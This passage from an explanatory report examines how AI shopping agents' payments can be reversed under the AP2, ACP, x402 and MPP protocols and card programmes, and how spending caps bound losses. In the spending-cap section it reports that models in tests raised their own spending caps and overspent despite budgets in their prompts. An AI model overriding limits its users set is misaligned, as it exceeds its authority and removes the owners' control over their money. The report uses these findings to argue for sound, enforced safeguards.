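| Hotel 40 minutes from the beach | The user, by naming a maximum distance, or the provider, by asking for one | The request and any follow-up questions |
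| Fare without checked bags | The airline, by stating the change clearly, or the provider, by checking the new terms | The counteroffer and the user's baggage needs |

The chip card is an imperfect precedent for purchases by AI agents. In a counterfeit dispute, the banks could check whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. Both sides had also agreed to the network's rules, and there was standard equipment to buy. No equivalent device stops an agent from misunderstanding people, and a dispute over whether a hotel is "near the beach" could cost more to investigate than the room. Chips also did not prevent fraud in online purchases, and much of the fraud moved there.

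The precedent best supports a narrow rule. If the user's recorded instruction contains a term that a computer can check, such as a date, a price or a refund condition, and the agent breaks it, the provider should pay. The issuer could refund the user first and then collect from the provider, much as it now collects from merchants. Providers could price the risk or insure against it, as Wagman expects, and users would pay slightly higher fees. The user would still bear losses from unmet subjective preferences unless the provider had promised more.

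Card networks could write such a rule into their contracts, since Visa already requires agent platforms to register. The rule would be much harder to apply to an agent that pays an airline in stablecoins from its own wallet. There would be no issuer to refund the $2,000 and pursue the provider, so the family would have to bring the claim itself, under whatever terms it accepted when it signed up.

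## How agent payment protocols handle reversal

Making an AI provider pay for breaking a recorded instruction requires a record of that instruction. Several companies have published protocols, which are shared rules for the messages that agents, sellers and payment companies exchange during a purchase. Some of these protocols produce such a record. A user with a bad purchase also needs to know who can start a reversal, by when, what evidence is required, and who pays for it.

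### AP2's mandates

AP2 has the most detailed record of what the user wanted. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the user's authorisation into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent pays. The company that holds the user's card details checks it, as do the merchant's payment processor and the card network, if there is one. Both mandates refer to the merchant's signed cart through a hash, a short code computed from the cart's contents. If anyone changes the cart, the code no longer matches.

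A user who is present sees the final cart and signs both mandates. If the user will be absent, they instead sign open mandates in advance, which limit what the agent may buy and how it may pay. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that exact cart and payment. The merchant and the payment companies receive both the open and closed mandates, and ordinary software, not a language model, must confirm that the purchase falls within the user's limits. Each open mandate names the agent's key, so another program couldn't use a copied mandate.

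According to AP2's documentation, an open payment mandate can set a budget, a range for the amount, the permitted payees and payment instruments, and conditions for repeat use. The limit on payment instruments probably matters most for reversal, because a user who permits only a credit card keeps the right to dispute the purchase, even if the seller prefers stablecoins.

Mandates can also record refund terms. In AP2 version 0.1, the cart includes any refund conditions, and the instructions for an unattended purchase can make refundability a criterion. AP2's sample purchase, a $120 pair of shoes, has a refund period of 30, presumably days. The shop is the one promising the refund. The mandate makes that promise easier to prove, but AP2 has no procedure for collecting the money if the shop breaks it.

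In the family holiday example, the user might sign an open mandate for flights on the weekend of 12 June, with the date set as a limit that the airline's software can check. If the agent then tries to book 19 June, the airline has to reject the order, so nobody needs a refund.

The weak point is the earlier step in which the agent writes the mandate from the user's request. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves the method to the agent's developer. If the agent wrongly writes 19 June and the user signs without noticing, the mandate passes every later check. AP2 does require the signing screen to run on ordinary software, which should stop an agent from showing the user one date and recording another.

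AP2 also has a rule that could have prevented the purchase of the second desk. After an agent presents an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a signed rejection of the first. A frozen page doesn't count as a rejection, so the agent would have had to wait or ask the user. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the party most likely to be confused at that moment. The protection would be more dependable if the company holding the card details also refused to release them twice for the same task.

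### What the mandates prove in a dispute

Version 0.1 describes six kinds of dispute. It uses the older names "cart mandate", for a purchase the user approves directly, and "intent mandate", for instructions signed in advance. The specification presents its list as a guide to who could be liable, but for each case it gives only the evidence, so the last column below is an inference from the card rules.

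| What happened | Evidence from AP2 | Probable effect on a card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The user made the purchase and later calls it fraud | The mandate the user signed | Helps the merchant |
| The agent chose the wrong item and the user approved the cart | The signed cart, which shows the wrong item | Helps the merchant |
| The agent bought the wrong item on its own, against signed instructions | The difference between the instructions and the purchase | Helps the user, but on no obvious ground |
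| The merchant never delivered | The mandate and payment confirmation, with no proof of delivery | Helps the user |
| A fraudster took over the user's account | Records of how someone logged in and signed | Depends on whether the records reveal the fraudster |
| Someone altered the order on its way to the merchant | Signatures that no longer match | The merchant should reject the order before payment |

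The hardest case is when an agent buys the wrong item, contrary to the user's signed instructions. The user can prove that the agent did not follow them, but the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

AP2 could change the legal position here in a way its designers don't discuss. The airline's argument for apparent authority depends on it not having seen the user's instructions. Under version 0.2, the airline receives the relevant limits and has to check them. If it sells tickets for 19 June after receiving a mandate for 12 June, that argument is much weaker. A court or card network could reasonably hold it liable for skipping the check.

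This helps only with limits that software can test. A mandate can include the agent's own summary of the request, such as "a hotel near the beach", but the hotel can't easily judge whether 40 minutes away counts as near. The user has authorised a price and left the rest to the agent, although Wagman's article argues that authorising an agent to spend does not authorise it to judge.

Under version 0.1, an AI agent could be held accountable if one of its decisive choices was wrong, but the example given is a fraudster taking over an agent's account rather than an agent making a mistake such as misreading a date. Someone would still have to decide which company is responsible for the agent.

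Version 0.2 adds signed receipts, which show whether the merchant accepted the checkout and whether the processor accepted the payment. It also specifies how to verify the evidence in a dispute:

1. Repeat the merchant's original checks on the checkout mandate.
2. Recompute the hash of the cart.
3. Check the payment mandate against that hash.
4. Confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate.

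If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 does not cover the decision itself, how long anyone must keep the records, or how a bank would retrieve them.

Those omissions could matter a good deal. A Visa dispute over goods that never arrived can begin as late as 540 days after the payment, and a company that deleted its mandates after 90 days would no longer have them as evidence. The network and the company holding the card details can supply the payment mandate, but only the merchant and the agent can supply the checkout mandate, which shows what the agent ordered. A user whose agent booked the wrong flights would need to get the checkout mandate from either the airline, which wants to keep the money, or the AI provider, which may not want to prove its own product's mistake. According to the specification, an automatic way to retrieve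 it would be valuable.

AP2 works above the payment rail, so the rail determines whether and how a payment can be reversed. A card purchase keeps the usual chargeback. But AP2's documentation says it also complements x402, a protocol used for stablecoin payments. A user could therefore have complete signed records of a stablecoin payment but no issuer to dispute it with. The records might still help in court or in a claim against the AI provider.

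### Card tokens and the card networks' programmes

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in September 2025, changes less. It lets an agent complete a merchant's checkout without handling the user's card number. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the protocol put payment details in an encrypted token and required users to agree explicitly to each step. Stripe's version of the token, the Shared Payment Token, works only for a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

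According to Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, the seller then charges the token through its existing payment system. The ordinary chargeback procedure therefore still applies. The token's limits reduce what a thief or a malfunctioning agent could spend, but they don't help a user whose agent bought the wrong $80 lamp from the intended shop.

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt at selling through ChatGPT, in autumn 2025. It soon moved away from the feature and by March 2026 had replaced it with tools for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). No one has shown that reversal had much to do with the protocol's slow start.

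Visa's and Mastercard's programmes likewise add identification and evidence to the existing dispute system. When Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, Visa executive Jack Forestell said disputes over agents' purchases would follow the same essential rules as any others. His two tests, as reported by Fortune (2026), are whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said the approach might change in some cases.

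Card dispute rules might have to cover mistakes made by AI agents. If an agent books flights for the wrong weekend, the user did intend to buy flights, though not those flights, and the airline processed the order correctly. Card rules have always covered cardholders and merchants, but in this case the agent made the mistake. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent could help establish what the user asked for, but someone would still have to write a rule for agents' mistakes.

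The programmes also rely on prevention. Visa's controls include spending limits, required approvals and lists of approved merchants. Schisgall reports in *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership* that Visa and OpenAI will also work on business applications of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Prevention matters more for businesses, because a company whose agent overspends has fewer legal rights against its bank than a consumer does.

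### ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is initially available to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through the agents OpenAI calls dots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that requires a security check for every purchase while hiding the user's real card details from the agent.

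*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an agent makes a card purchase. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay.

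Under this design, the agent in the desk example couldn't have bought the second desk without the user's approval. A second request for $500 would have been an obvious sign that something had gone wrong. Approval is less reliable for the flights. A hurried user might check the price and the airline but not the date, and the approval record would then support the airline in a dispute, as the signed cart supports the seller of the blue shoes.

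Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT wallet keep their cards' protections for eligible disputes with merchants, such as over a defective item. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that users deal directly with the merchants, which keep control of returns. OpenAI has therefore added no refund right or new ground for disputes. A user who approved the wrong lamp has to rely on the shop's returns policy, but one who received a broken lamp can also dispute the charge with the card issuer.

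American Express cardholders might eventually get better protection. According to Newsroom America, the wallet is the first integration of American Express's agentic commerce programme, under which the company has promised to cover certain errors by registered agents. But that protection applies only when the purchase differs from the approved record. This should rarely happen in a wallet where the user approves the exact items and total, so most remaining mistakes would be ones the user had approved, which the protection would not cover.

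OpenAI expects to loosen the approval requirement. Over time, according to Constantin, users would hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods. The record would then show something like permission to spend $300 on household goods in November, rather than permission to buy a particular lamp. It would be harder for a merchant to prove that the cardholder wanted the lamp, since a general record of delegation doesn't prove consent to each order. Users might find it easier to reverse purchases just as they stopped reviewing them, and merchants would bear the cost of those reversals.

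Some merchants already avoid the problem by turning agents away. Two days before the wallet's launch, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may mistake agents' legitimate orders for fraud and decline or cancel them.

### x402 from request to settlement

An x402 payment has no card issuer behind it unless the two sides choose a card. Allen and colleagues describe the basic exchange:

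1. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the amount and the recipient.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation.
4. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for the seller, verifies the authorisation and settles the payment.
5. The server returns the data with a confirmation of the payment.

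In the basic scheme, called "exact", the agent authorises a transfer of exactly the quoted amount. Its signature covers the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't raise the price or send the money elsewhere. The scheme has no way to refund a transfer once the blockchain has recorded it, so the user depends on the seller's goodwill to get the money back.

The confirmation is good evidence only that the agent paid. If the server returns yesterday's prices or an empty page, the payment looks the same as one that bought the right data. There is also no built-in record of what the user wanted. In Cloudflare's sample code, a developer can supply a function that asks the user to confirm each payment or replace it with null so that the agent pays automatically, and the signature on the payment is valid either way.

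Vauban Research's *x402 V2 Payment Lifecycle Finite State Machine* (2026), an independent proposal from May, tries to fill part of this gap. It points out that x402 defines three messages, for the price, the signed payment and the confirmation, but no standard stages before or after them. An auditor can't tell from the receipts alone whether a refund followed a genuine payment. Under the proposal, each refund would include a hash of the original payment's receipt. A refund couldn't exceed the amount paid, and by default a seller could issue only one per payment, within 30 days.

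The proposal would make refunds easier to audit but not more likely. Only the merchant or the facilitator could start one, so a user who paid and received an empty page would still have to ask. The seller could issue a refund within 30 days but would not be required to.

Payment companies also offer refund tools on top of stablecoin payments. Stripe's *Machine payments* covers payments over x402, and sellers can issue refunds through the same software they use for other customers. Coinbase's separate payments service lets a merchant make several partial refunds, up to the amount it collected. These tools should help honest sellers, who might otherwise have to look up a wallet address and send $3 by hand, but a seller that doesn't want to refund can ignore them. An escrow extension to x402 would go further by holding the money before the seller can collect it.

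### Paying later

Cloudflare's deferred scheme instead delivers the content before payment. The server's 402 reply offers deferred payment and includes an identifier and a link to the seller's terms. The agent signs a commitment to pay, and the server checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. The server then returns the content. None of these steps uses a blockchain. The seller later uses the identifier to collect the payment.

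During the delay, the buyer has both the data and the money, so the seller bears the risk that the buyer usually bears. If a crawler buys pages steadily throughout the day and pays at midnight, the average purchase waits 12 hours for payment. An operator who checks the log in the evening could find that the crawler had bought the same page 4,000 times and raise it with the seller before paying. Under the "exact" scheme, the crawler would already have paid, and the operator would have to ask for a refund.

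Allen and colleagues cite disputes as one reason to delay settlement, but their initial proposal doesn't define a dispute. It has no message for rejecting a charge, no deadline for objecting, and no one to decide whether the buyer or the seller is right. The linked terms could cover all this, and a large publisher and an AI company might well negotiate them. But an agent visiting an unfamiliar site would have to accept whatever terms it found there.

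A buyer's options after being billed depend on how they pay. In Cloudflare's trial, buyers connect a credit card or bank account, so they may also have the usual rights that come with those payment methods. Buyers who settle in stablecoins can refuse to pay only in the hours before settlement. That delay gives them more time to stop a mistaken payment, though it doesn't make anyone notice the mistake sooner.

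### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe developed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with Tempo, a start-up whose blockchain is designed for stablecoin payments. Fortune (2026) reports that MPP launched in March and that Visa contributed to it. Like x402, MPP builds on the 402 status code. Its draft standard, *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), describes an exchange in which the server sends a challenge stating what it requires, the agent answers with a credential that proves payment, and the server returns a receipt. The same exchange can carry a card or cryptocurrency payment, and a separate specification for each payment method defines how the payment is settled.

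MPP's *Refunds* states that the protocol has no refund procedure. When an agent makes a one-time stablecoin payment, the money reaches the seller immediately, and any refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. The documentation advises sellers to handle refunds promptly to avoid costly disputes. This advice makes sense for card payments, but sellers paid in stablecoins don't face chargebacks.

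The draft could leave a buyer particularly exposed because it lets a server verify a payment, then refuse access under its own policy and return an error. Servers may send receipts only with successful responses, so the buyer gets neither the data nor a receipt. On a blockchain, the ledger still shows the transfer, but Ryan and colleagues don't require the server to refund the buyer.

Other provisions reduce the need for refunds. The agent must check that the amount is reasonable and the recipient is the expected one, without relying on the seller's written description, which could be false. An agent can also attach a unique key to an order. If it sends the order again with the same key, the server should return its original response without processing the order twice. That would have solved the desk problem, provided that the agent reused the original key on its second attempt.

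MPP also offers sessions for agents that buy many small things from one seller. The agent deposits money on Tempo's blockchain and signs a voucher with each request. When the session closes, the server collects the amount covered by the vouchers and the rest returns to the agent. According to an earlier version of MPP's documentation, if the server stops responding, the agent can request closure itself and withdraw the money after a grace period.

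MPP's documentation calls this a built-in refund mechanism, but it returns only the money the agent hasn't spent. It protects the user from a seller that takes a large deposit and disappears. If the agent spent $1.50 on 75 useless queries at two cents each, the server can still claim the full amount.

Sellers can accept cards and stablecoins from the same server, according to MPP's *Stripe*. An agent can tell the server which methods it prefers by giving each a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 rules a method out. The draft's examples, which only illustrate the format, rank Tempo above Stripe. A developer who copied them could steer purchases towards final payments without considering refunds, and the user would probably never see the setting.

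Agents may have to use stablecoins rather than cards for small purchases. Stripe's minimum is 50 cents for a payment by card token and one cent for a stablecoin payment. The average x402 payment is about 14 cents, less than a third of the card minimum. An agent could combine purchases to reach that minimum, but it would have to buy everything from one seller.

### Whether the protocols leave reversal to the rail

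The answers to the four questions vary more with the payment rail than with the protocol.

| | Who can start a reversal | Until when | On what evidence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Whoever the payment method allows, such as the issuer for a card | The payment method's deadline | Signed mandates and receipts, as well as the usual evidence | Whoever the payment network's rules make liable |
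| Agentic Commerce Protocol, with a card | The issuer, after the user complains. The seller can also refund | Usually 120 days for a dispute | The seller's order and delivery records | The merchant, if it loses |
| Card networks' agent programmes and ChatGPT Wallet | The issuer, after the user complains. The seller can also refund | Usually 120 days for a dispute | The same records, with proof of the agent's identity or the user's approval | The merchant, if it loses. American Express has promised to cover some agent errors |
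| x402, "exact" scheme | The seller, by refund | No deadline | Whatever the seller accepts | The seller if it refunds, otherwise the user |
| x402, proposed deferred scheme | The buyer can object before paying. Afterwards, the payment method decides | Until settlement, then the payment method's deadline | The signed commitment and usage logs | Undefined before settlement |
| MPP, one-time stablecoin payment | The seller, by refund | No deadline | Whatever the seller accepts | The seller if it refunds, otherwise the user |
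| MPP, session | Either side can close the session to return unused money | Until the server claims the money | The agent's signed vouchers | The user, for everything the vouchers cover |

None of these protocols gives users a general right to recover a completed payment beyond what the payment rail already provides. Commercial commentators largely agree. The software vendor Robylon calls AP2 "better evidence for an argument whose rules haven't been written". BlindPay's *AP2 vs ACP vs x402* argues that all three protocols confirm an agent's permission to spend, but none reconciles what the agent actually spent.

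AP2's receipts now record what the merchant and the processor accepted, so accountants have something to reconcile. Many of the rules for disputes also exist already. Card networks have procedures that can use a signed mandate when a merchant never delivers, or when there is a dispute over a purchase the user signed for. No rule yet covers an agent that breaks its instructions while the merchant does everything right.

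As with the blue shoes, better evidence can also work against the user. Today, a user who approved the wrong flights might win a dispute because the airline can't prove the approval or misses its deadline. AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet may well make a card payment harder to reverse after an ordinary careless approval like this.

The protocols do more to lower the stakes of agents' spending before the money moves than after. A record of a bad purchase doesn't make it smaller or help anyone notice it sooner. A merchant's check of travel dates, a key that identifies a repeated order and a face scan before each purchase can all stop a payment. Deferred settlement and MPP's sessions also keep some money from the seller for a while, so the protocols do more than record authorisation.

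A protocol may affect reversal most through the payment rail it lets the agent choose. Suppose a desk shop accepts both cards and stablecoins, and the agent pays $500 in stablecoins because its developer ranked them first. The user gives up the right to a chargeback, and the shop saves $14.80 in fees at the card rates Reppel and colleagues quote. Few people would accept that trade without a discount. An AP2 mandate restricted to cards, or a weight of zero for stablecoins in MPP, would prevent the stablecoin payment, but someone has to choose one of these settings before the agent starts shopping.

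## Whether spending caps bound the loss

A user can also set a spending cap before the agent starts shopping. Unlike a chargeback, a cap works on any payment rail, and it takes effect without anyone having to notice a bad payment or win a dispute. How much protection it gives depends on the kind of cap and who enforces it.

Suppose the user who wanted one $500 desk had given the agent a limit of $600.

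| Kind of cap | What it limits | Would it stop the second desk? |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | The size of any one payment | No, because each payment is only $500 |
| Per period | The total over a day, week or month | Yes, if both orders fall in the same period |
| By payee | Which sellers or addresses the agent can pay | No, because both orders go to the same shop |
| By category | Which types of merchant the agent can pay, sometimes with a total for each | Only if furniture has its own total |
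| Prefunded balance | Everything the agent can spend until someone adds money | Yes, unless the balance refills automatically |

Caps per period also differ in when the allowance renews. A rolling daily cap counts everything the agent spent in the previous 24 hours. A calendar cap resets at a fixed time, which on cards issued through Stripe is midnight UTC, or 7 p.m. in New York in winter. With a $500 daily calendar cap, an agent there could spend $500 just before seven and another $500 just after.

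Some caps apply only to a single session. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a budget that lasts until the session expires and an option that lets the software open sessions automatically. If each session allowed $100 and lasted an hour, an agent that got a new session as each one expired could spend $2,400 a day.

### Who enforces the cap

The easiest way to set a cap is to write it into the agent's prompt, but agents often overspend anyway. Liu, Tian and colleagues (*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026) gave agents tasks that required paid tools, set a strict budget and reported the cost after every call. Strong models frequently went over budget because they kept retrying or exploring without success. More advanced reasoning models complied better but were so cautious that they fell well short of what the budget allowed.

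Liu and colleagues got better results from separate planning software that blocks a purchase if the rest of the agent's plan looks unaffordable, so the agent has to find a cheaper plan. The software divides the price of each planned call by the estimated chance that the call will work, so a $2 data request with a 50% chance of success counts as $4.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found a similar gap between stating a limit and enforcing it. The experiment capped the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, that coding agents could use. Enforcement alone cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but it also lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. Telling the agents their budget had no more effect than adding a sentence with no useful content. *BAGEN* (2026), which tested five frontier agents, suggests one reason. The agents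 were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Tokens are not money, but there is no obvious reason to expect a shopping agent to manage its budget better.

A cap in the agent's software is firmer because ordinary code can refuse a payment whatever the model decides. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes a wrapper around the standard x402 software that checks each price before the agent signs. It limits spending per payment, over the past 24 hours and per seller's server, and it rejects repeated payments. These checks could stop a seller that inflates its price or draws the agent into repeated small charges. The paper tests how well the wrapper removes personal data from payment messages but reports no test of the spending limits. Those limits apply only to payments that go through the wrapper.

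Wang (2026), in *AESP*, moves the checks out of the agent's reach, into a separate process that also controls the signing keys. The process makes eight checks, shown here with the limits from Wang's example policy in units of one token:

1. The payment is no larger than 100.
2. The time is between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m.
3. The recipient is on a list of ten approved addresses.
4. The blockchain is one of three that the user allows.
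5. The type of transaction is one of four that the user allows.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy.
7. The payment leaves a balance of at least 10.
8. Total spending stays within 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month.

If a payment fails a check, the user has 30 minutes by default to approve it. The last check reserves the money in the same step, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the remaining budget. Raising a limit requires a fingerprint or face scan. Wang has built the software and designed an evaluation with 1,500 simulated requests, but hasn't yet reported the results.

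Wallet providers and card issuers can enforce spending caps in their own systems. Circle lets users limit what an agent's wallet spends per payment, day, week and month. If they set no limits, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month. Coinbase offers limits per call and per session, and according to its documentation, agents can't change them. For cards, Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes limits by amount, period, merchant category and country, which Stripe checks before approving a purchase.

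A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the money and block any payment above the cap. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that hard limits belong as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still hold when the software directing the agent misbehaves. But such limits can be rigid, expensive and publicly visible. A contract also can't detect whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent or whether the data the agent bought was useful.

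A spending cap binds only if the agent can't change it, wherever the cap is enforced. In tests of a commercial agent wallet, most models raised their own cap at least once (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, *I-HITL*, 2026).

### The most that a capped agent can lose

If a cap does bind, we can calculate the most that a fault can cost. Suppose an agent has a rolling cap of B per period P, and nobody stops the fault until a time k after it begins. Divide that time into stretches no longer than P. The number of stretches is k/P rounded up, written ⌈k/P⌉, and the agent can spend at most B in each. If N agents share the fault and users recover a share q of the money, then:

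worst loss = N · B · ⌈k/P⌉ · (1 − q)

Christiano's k counted decisions, but this one can measure time because the cap holds however many payments the agent makes.

Suppose a million people each let an agent spend $200 a day, and a faulty model update makes every agent waste its full allowance. If nobody notices for 30 days, the agents waste $6 billion. Even if users recover 90% of it, they lose $600 million. If payments are final but an alarm stops the agents within an hour, users lose at most $200 million.

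| | Stopped within an hour | Stopped after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Users recover 90% | $20 million | $600 million |
| Users recover nothing | $200 million | $6 billion |

Reversible payments are better in either column, but a slow response can cancel the advantage. To lose less than users of the irreversible rail with a one-hour alarm, card users in this example would have to recover more than 96.7% of the money or stop the agents in fewer than ten days. A bank that offers generous refunds but sends only monthly statements could leave its customers worse off than a stablecoin wallet that detects unusual spending at once.

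An even faster alarm wouldn't lower the $200 million bound, because an agent could spend all $200 in the first minute. Wang acknowledges this weakness in AESP, where an agent can use up the remaining daily budget within seconds after the permitted hours begin. An hourly cap of $20 would reduce the bound for a one-hour fault to $20 million, but the user would have to approve any purchase over $20.

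The faster the agents normally buy, the closer the loss comes to the bound. If a million agents each spread their $200 evenly over the day, a fault that lasts an hour would cost about $8 million. But if each agent makes 1,000 payments an hour at the average x402 price of 14 cents, it spends $140 in that hour, and the million agents would lose $140 million before the alarm stopped them.

### What the calculation leaves out

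The recoverable share, q, is probably the least certain number in the example. A 90% recovery rate is optimistic for payments that were authorised but wrong, since card dispute rules often give no grounds for reversing them. The rate is also likely to fall as deadlines pass, and the five-banking-day window for reversing the first ACH payments would close long before day 30.

Most of the $5.4 billion that users recover in the 30-day example would come from merchants and their banks. If the agents made purchases of $100 each, users would have 60 million payments to dispute, more than half the number of disputes Visa handled worldwide in 2025. At the lower end of Mastercard's cost estimate, processing these disputes would cost banks about $545 million, nearly as much as the users lose.

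The formula also treats k as the moment when losses stop, which may come well after the alarm. Under AESP, a user can freeze an agent so that it signs nothing more, but the freeze doesn't recall payments already signed or money already in escrow. It would take much longer than an hour for a million users to each read a warning and press a button. The loss would stay at $200 million only if the model's developer or the payment provider could stop all the agents at once.

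Calendar caps weaken the bound because a fault can span one more renewal than the formula allows. For the 30-day fault, this raises the loss from $600 million to $620 million. For the one-hour fault, it doubles the loss to $400 million if the hour includes midnight.

### Faults that many agents share

The most important number is how many agents are in use. A user who sets a $200 cap is considering only one agent and may easily afford to lose $200. Whether all users' combined losses are also manageable depends on whether their agents go wrong separately or at the same time.

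Suppose each of the million agents has a one in 1,000 chance of wasting its $200 on any day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 agents fail each day and the total loss stays close to $200,000. If every failure comes from a shared fault, all the agents fail together about once every 1,000 days and the loss is $200 million. The average daily loss is the same in both cases. A payment company could insure users against the independent failures for about 20 cents a day each, but would need very large reserves to survive the shared one.

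Shared faults are plausible because many agents run on a few companies' models. Gong cites a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers named. Two agents with different brands and wallets could therefore misread the same web page in the same way. Users can reduce this risk through their own caps only by lowering them.

A provider could also cap its agents' combined daily spending. If the million agents normally spend $10 million a day, the provider could pause payments when the day's total reaches $20 million. That would reduce the worst one-day loss from $200 million to $20 million. The cap might also block legitimate purchases on the busiest shopping day of the year, so the provider would need staff ready to check the spending and raise the limit.

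### Caps that don't add up

The formula assumes that B covers everything the agent can spend. If the agent has several accounts, B is the sum of their caps, which is easy to lose track of. On Stripe, a limit on a card covers that card and any it replaces, while a limit on the cardholder covers all of that person's cards. A user who gives an agent five cards, each with a daily limit of $200, lets it spend up to $1,000 a day unless the cardholder also has a limit.

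Separate limits for different currencies add up. AESP sets a limit for each token on each blockchain and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with a daily limit of 500 in each of two dollar-pegged stablecoins can spend $1,000 a day. When several limits cover a payment, Stripe and Circle apply the strictest. AESP instead approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so an old, generous policy can let through a payment that a newer, stricter one would block.

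Agents can also hand work to other agents, each with its own budget. AESP subtracts everything a helper spends from the budget of the parent agent that created it. *Concordat* (2026), a system for managing agents' tasks, instead subtracts the helper's allowance from the parent's budget at the start. An early version accepted negative allowances, and subtracting one raised the parent's budget, so delegating work could increase the total budget. The next version fixed this error and another that let agents keep working after their dollar budget ran out.

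Spending can exceed even a correctly configured cap. Stripe warns that its running totals can be up to 30 seconds late, so an agent that pays once a second could make about 30 payments too many. Tips and fees that merchants add later can also push a card over its limit. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* tells businesses to watch for over-captures, in which a merchant collects more than the issuer approved. On a blockchain, an agent's wallet may already have given another program permission to withdraw tokens. Circle's checks don't revoke that permission, so the program can still use it despite a cap the user sets later.

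### Caps set too high

Users have to set a cap high enough for their largest ordinary purchase. Someone who raises a $200 daily cap to $2,000 for a family's flights, then forgets to lower it, has multiplied the possible daily loss by ten. Leaving the cap at $200 and approving the flights separately, as AESP allows, would be safer. But frequent exceptions add approval requests, and Wang warns that a user who receives 50 in half an hour may stop reading them. AESP doesn't yet limit the number of requests.

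Many users will probably keep the default spending limit, so the default matters. Stripe's default for a new card is $500 a day. If a million agents each spent $500 a day for 30 days and users recovered 90% of the money, the loss would be $1.5 billion. Circle's default is 100 USDC a month. If the same agents spent up to that limit over the same period and users recovered nothing, the loss would be at most about $100 million, or $200 million if the allowance renewed partway through. In this comparison, the low monthly cap limits losses more than the high daily cap, even though Circle's payments can't be reversed and card payments can.

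A monthly cap is especially useful when nobody checks the agent every day. It lets the user set a daily limit high enough for a busy day without allowing that much spending every day of the month. Wang's example policy allows 500 a day, which would total 15,000 over 30 days, but caps spending in any calendar month at 5,000.

### Commitments beyond the first payment

A cap limits payments, but an agent can also commit its user to pay later. In one day, an agent with a $200 cap could sign up for 13 subscriptions at $15 a month. The first payments total $195, which is within the cap, but the subscriptions cost $2,340 over a year if nobody cancels them. A later cap might block the renewals, but blocking a payment doesn't necessarily cancel the contract.

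Debts work similarly. If the agent pays a $200 deposit on a nonrefundable $2,000 hotel stay, only $200 counts towards the cap, but the user may owe another $1,800. For the formula to hold, B would have to include the full commitment when the agent makes it. Circle does something like this for token allowances, counting the full amount towards the limit as soon as the agent grants the allowance.

Trading losses are harder to cap because the amount at risk can change after the trade. An agent might use $200 as security for a much larger position and lose more than $200 if the price moves sharply against it. If it sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, the possible loss has no fixed limit, since the price can keep rising. A trading agent therefore needs a cap on its positions, including pending orders, as well as on the money it pays out.

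### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, long before language models could trade, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its automated order system malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The losses, roughly $10 million a minute, mounted faster than the firm could detect them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

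Knight had updated the software that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function, which the new system accidentally switched on. The function no longer kept count of how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' requests were complete. The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

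Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexpected trades, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop new orders. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit and lost about 7% of their value. At the same rate of loss, a working limit would have kept the cost to around $140,000. Some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm did shut down automatically when they passed their loss limits.

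Detection did little to help. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior employees saw the positions growing soon after trading began, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, fell behind as trading volume rose and couldn't stop the orders. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers. In the formula's terms, the attempted repair increased N while k was still running.

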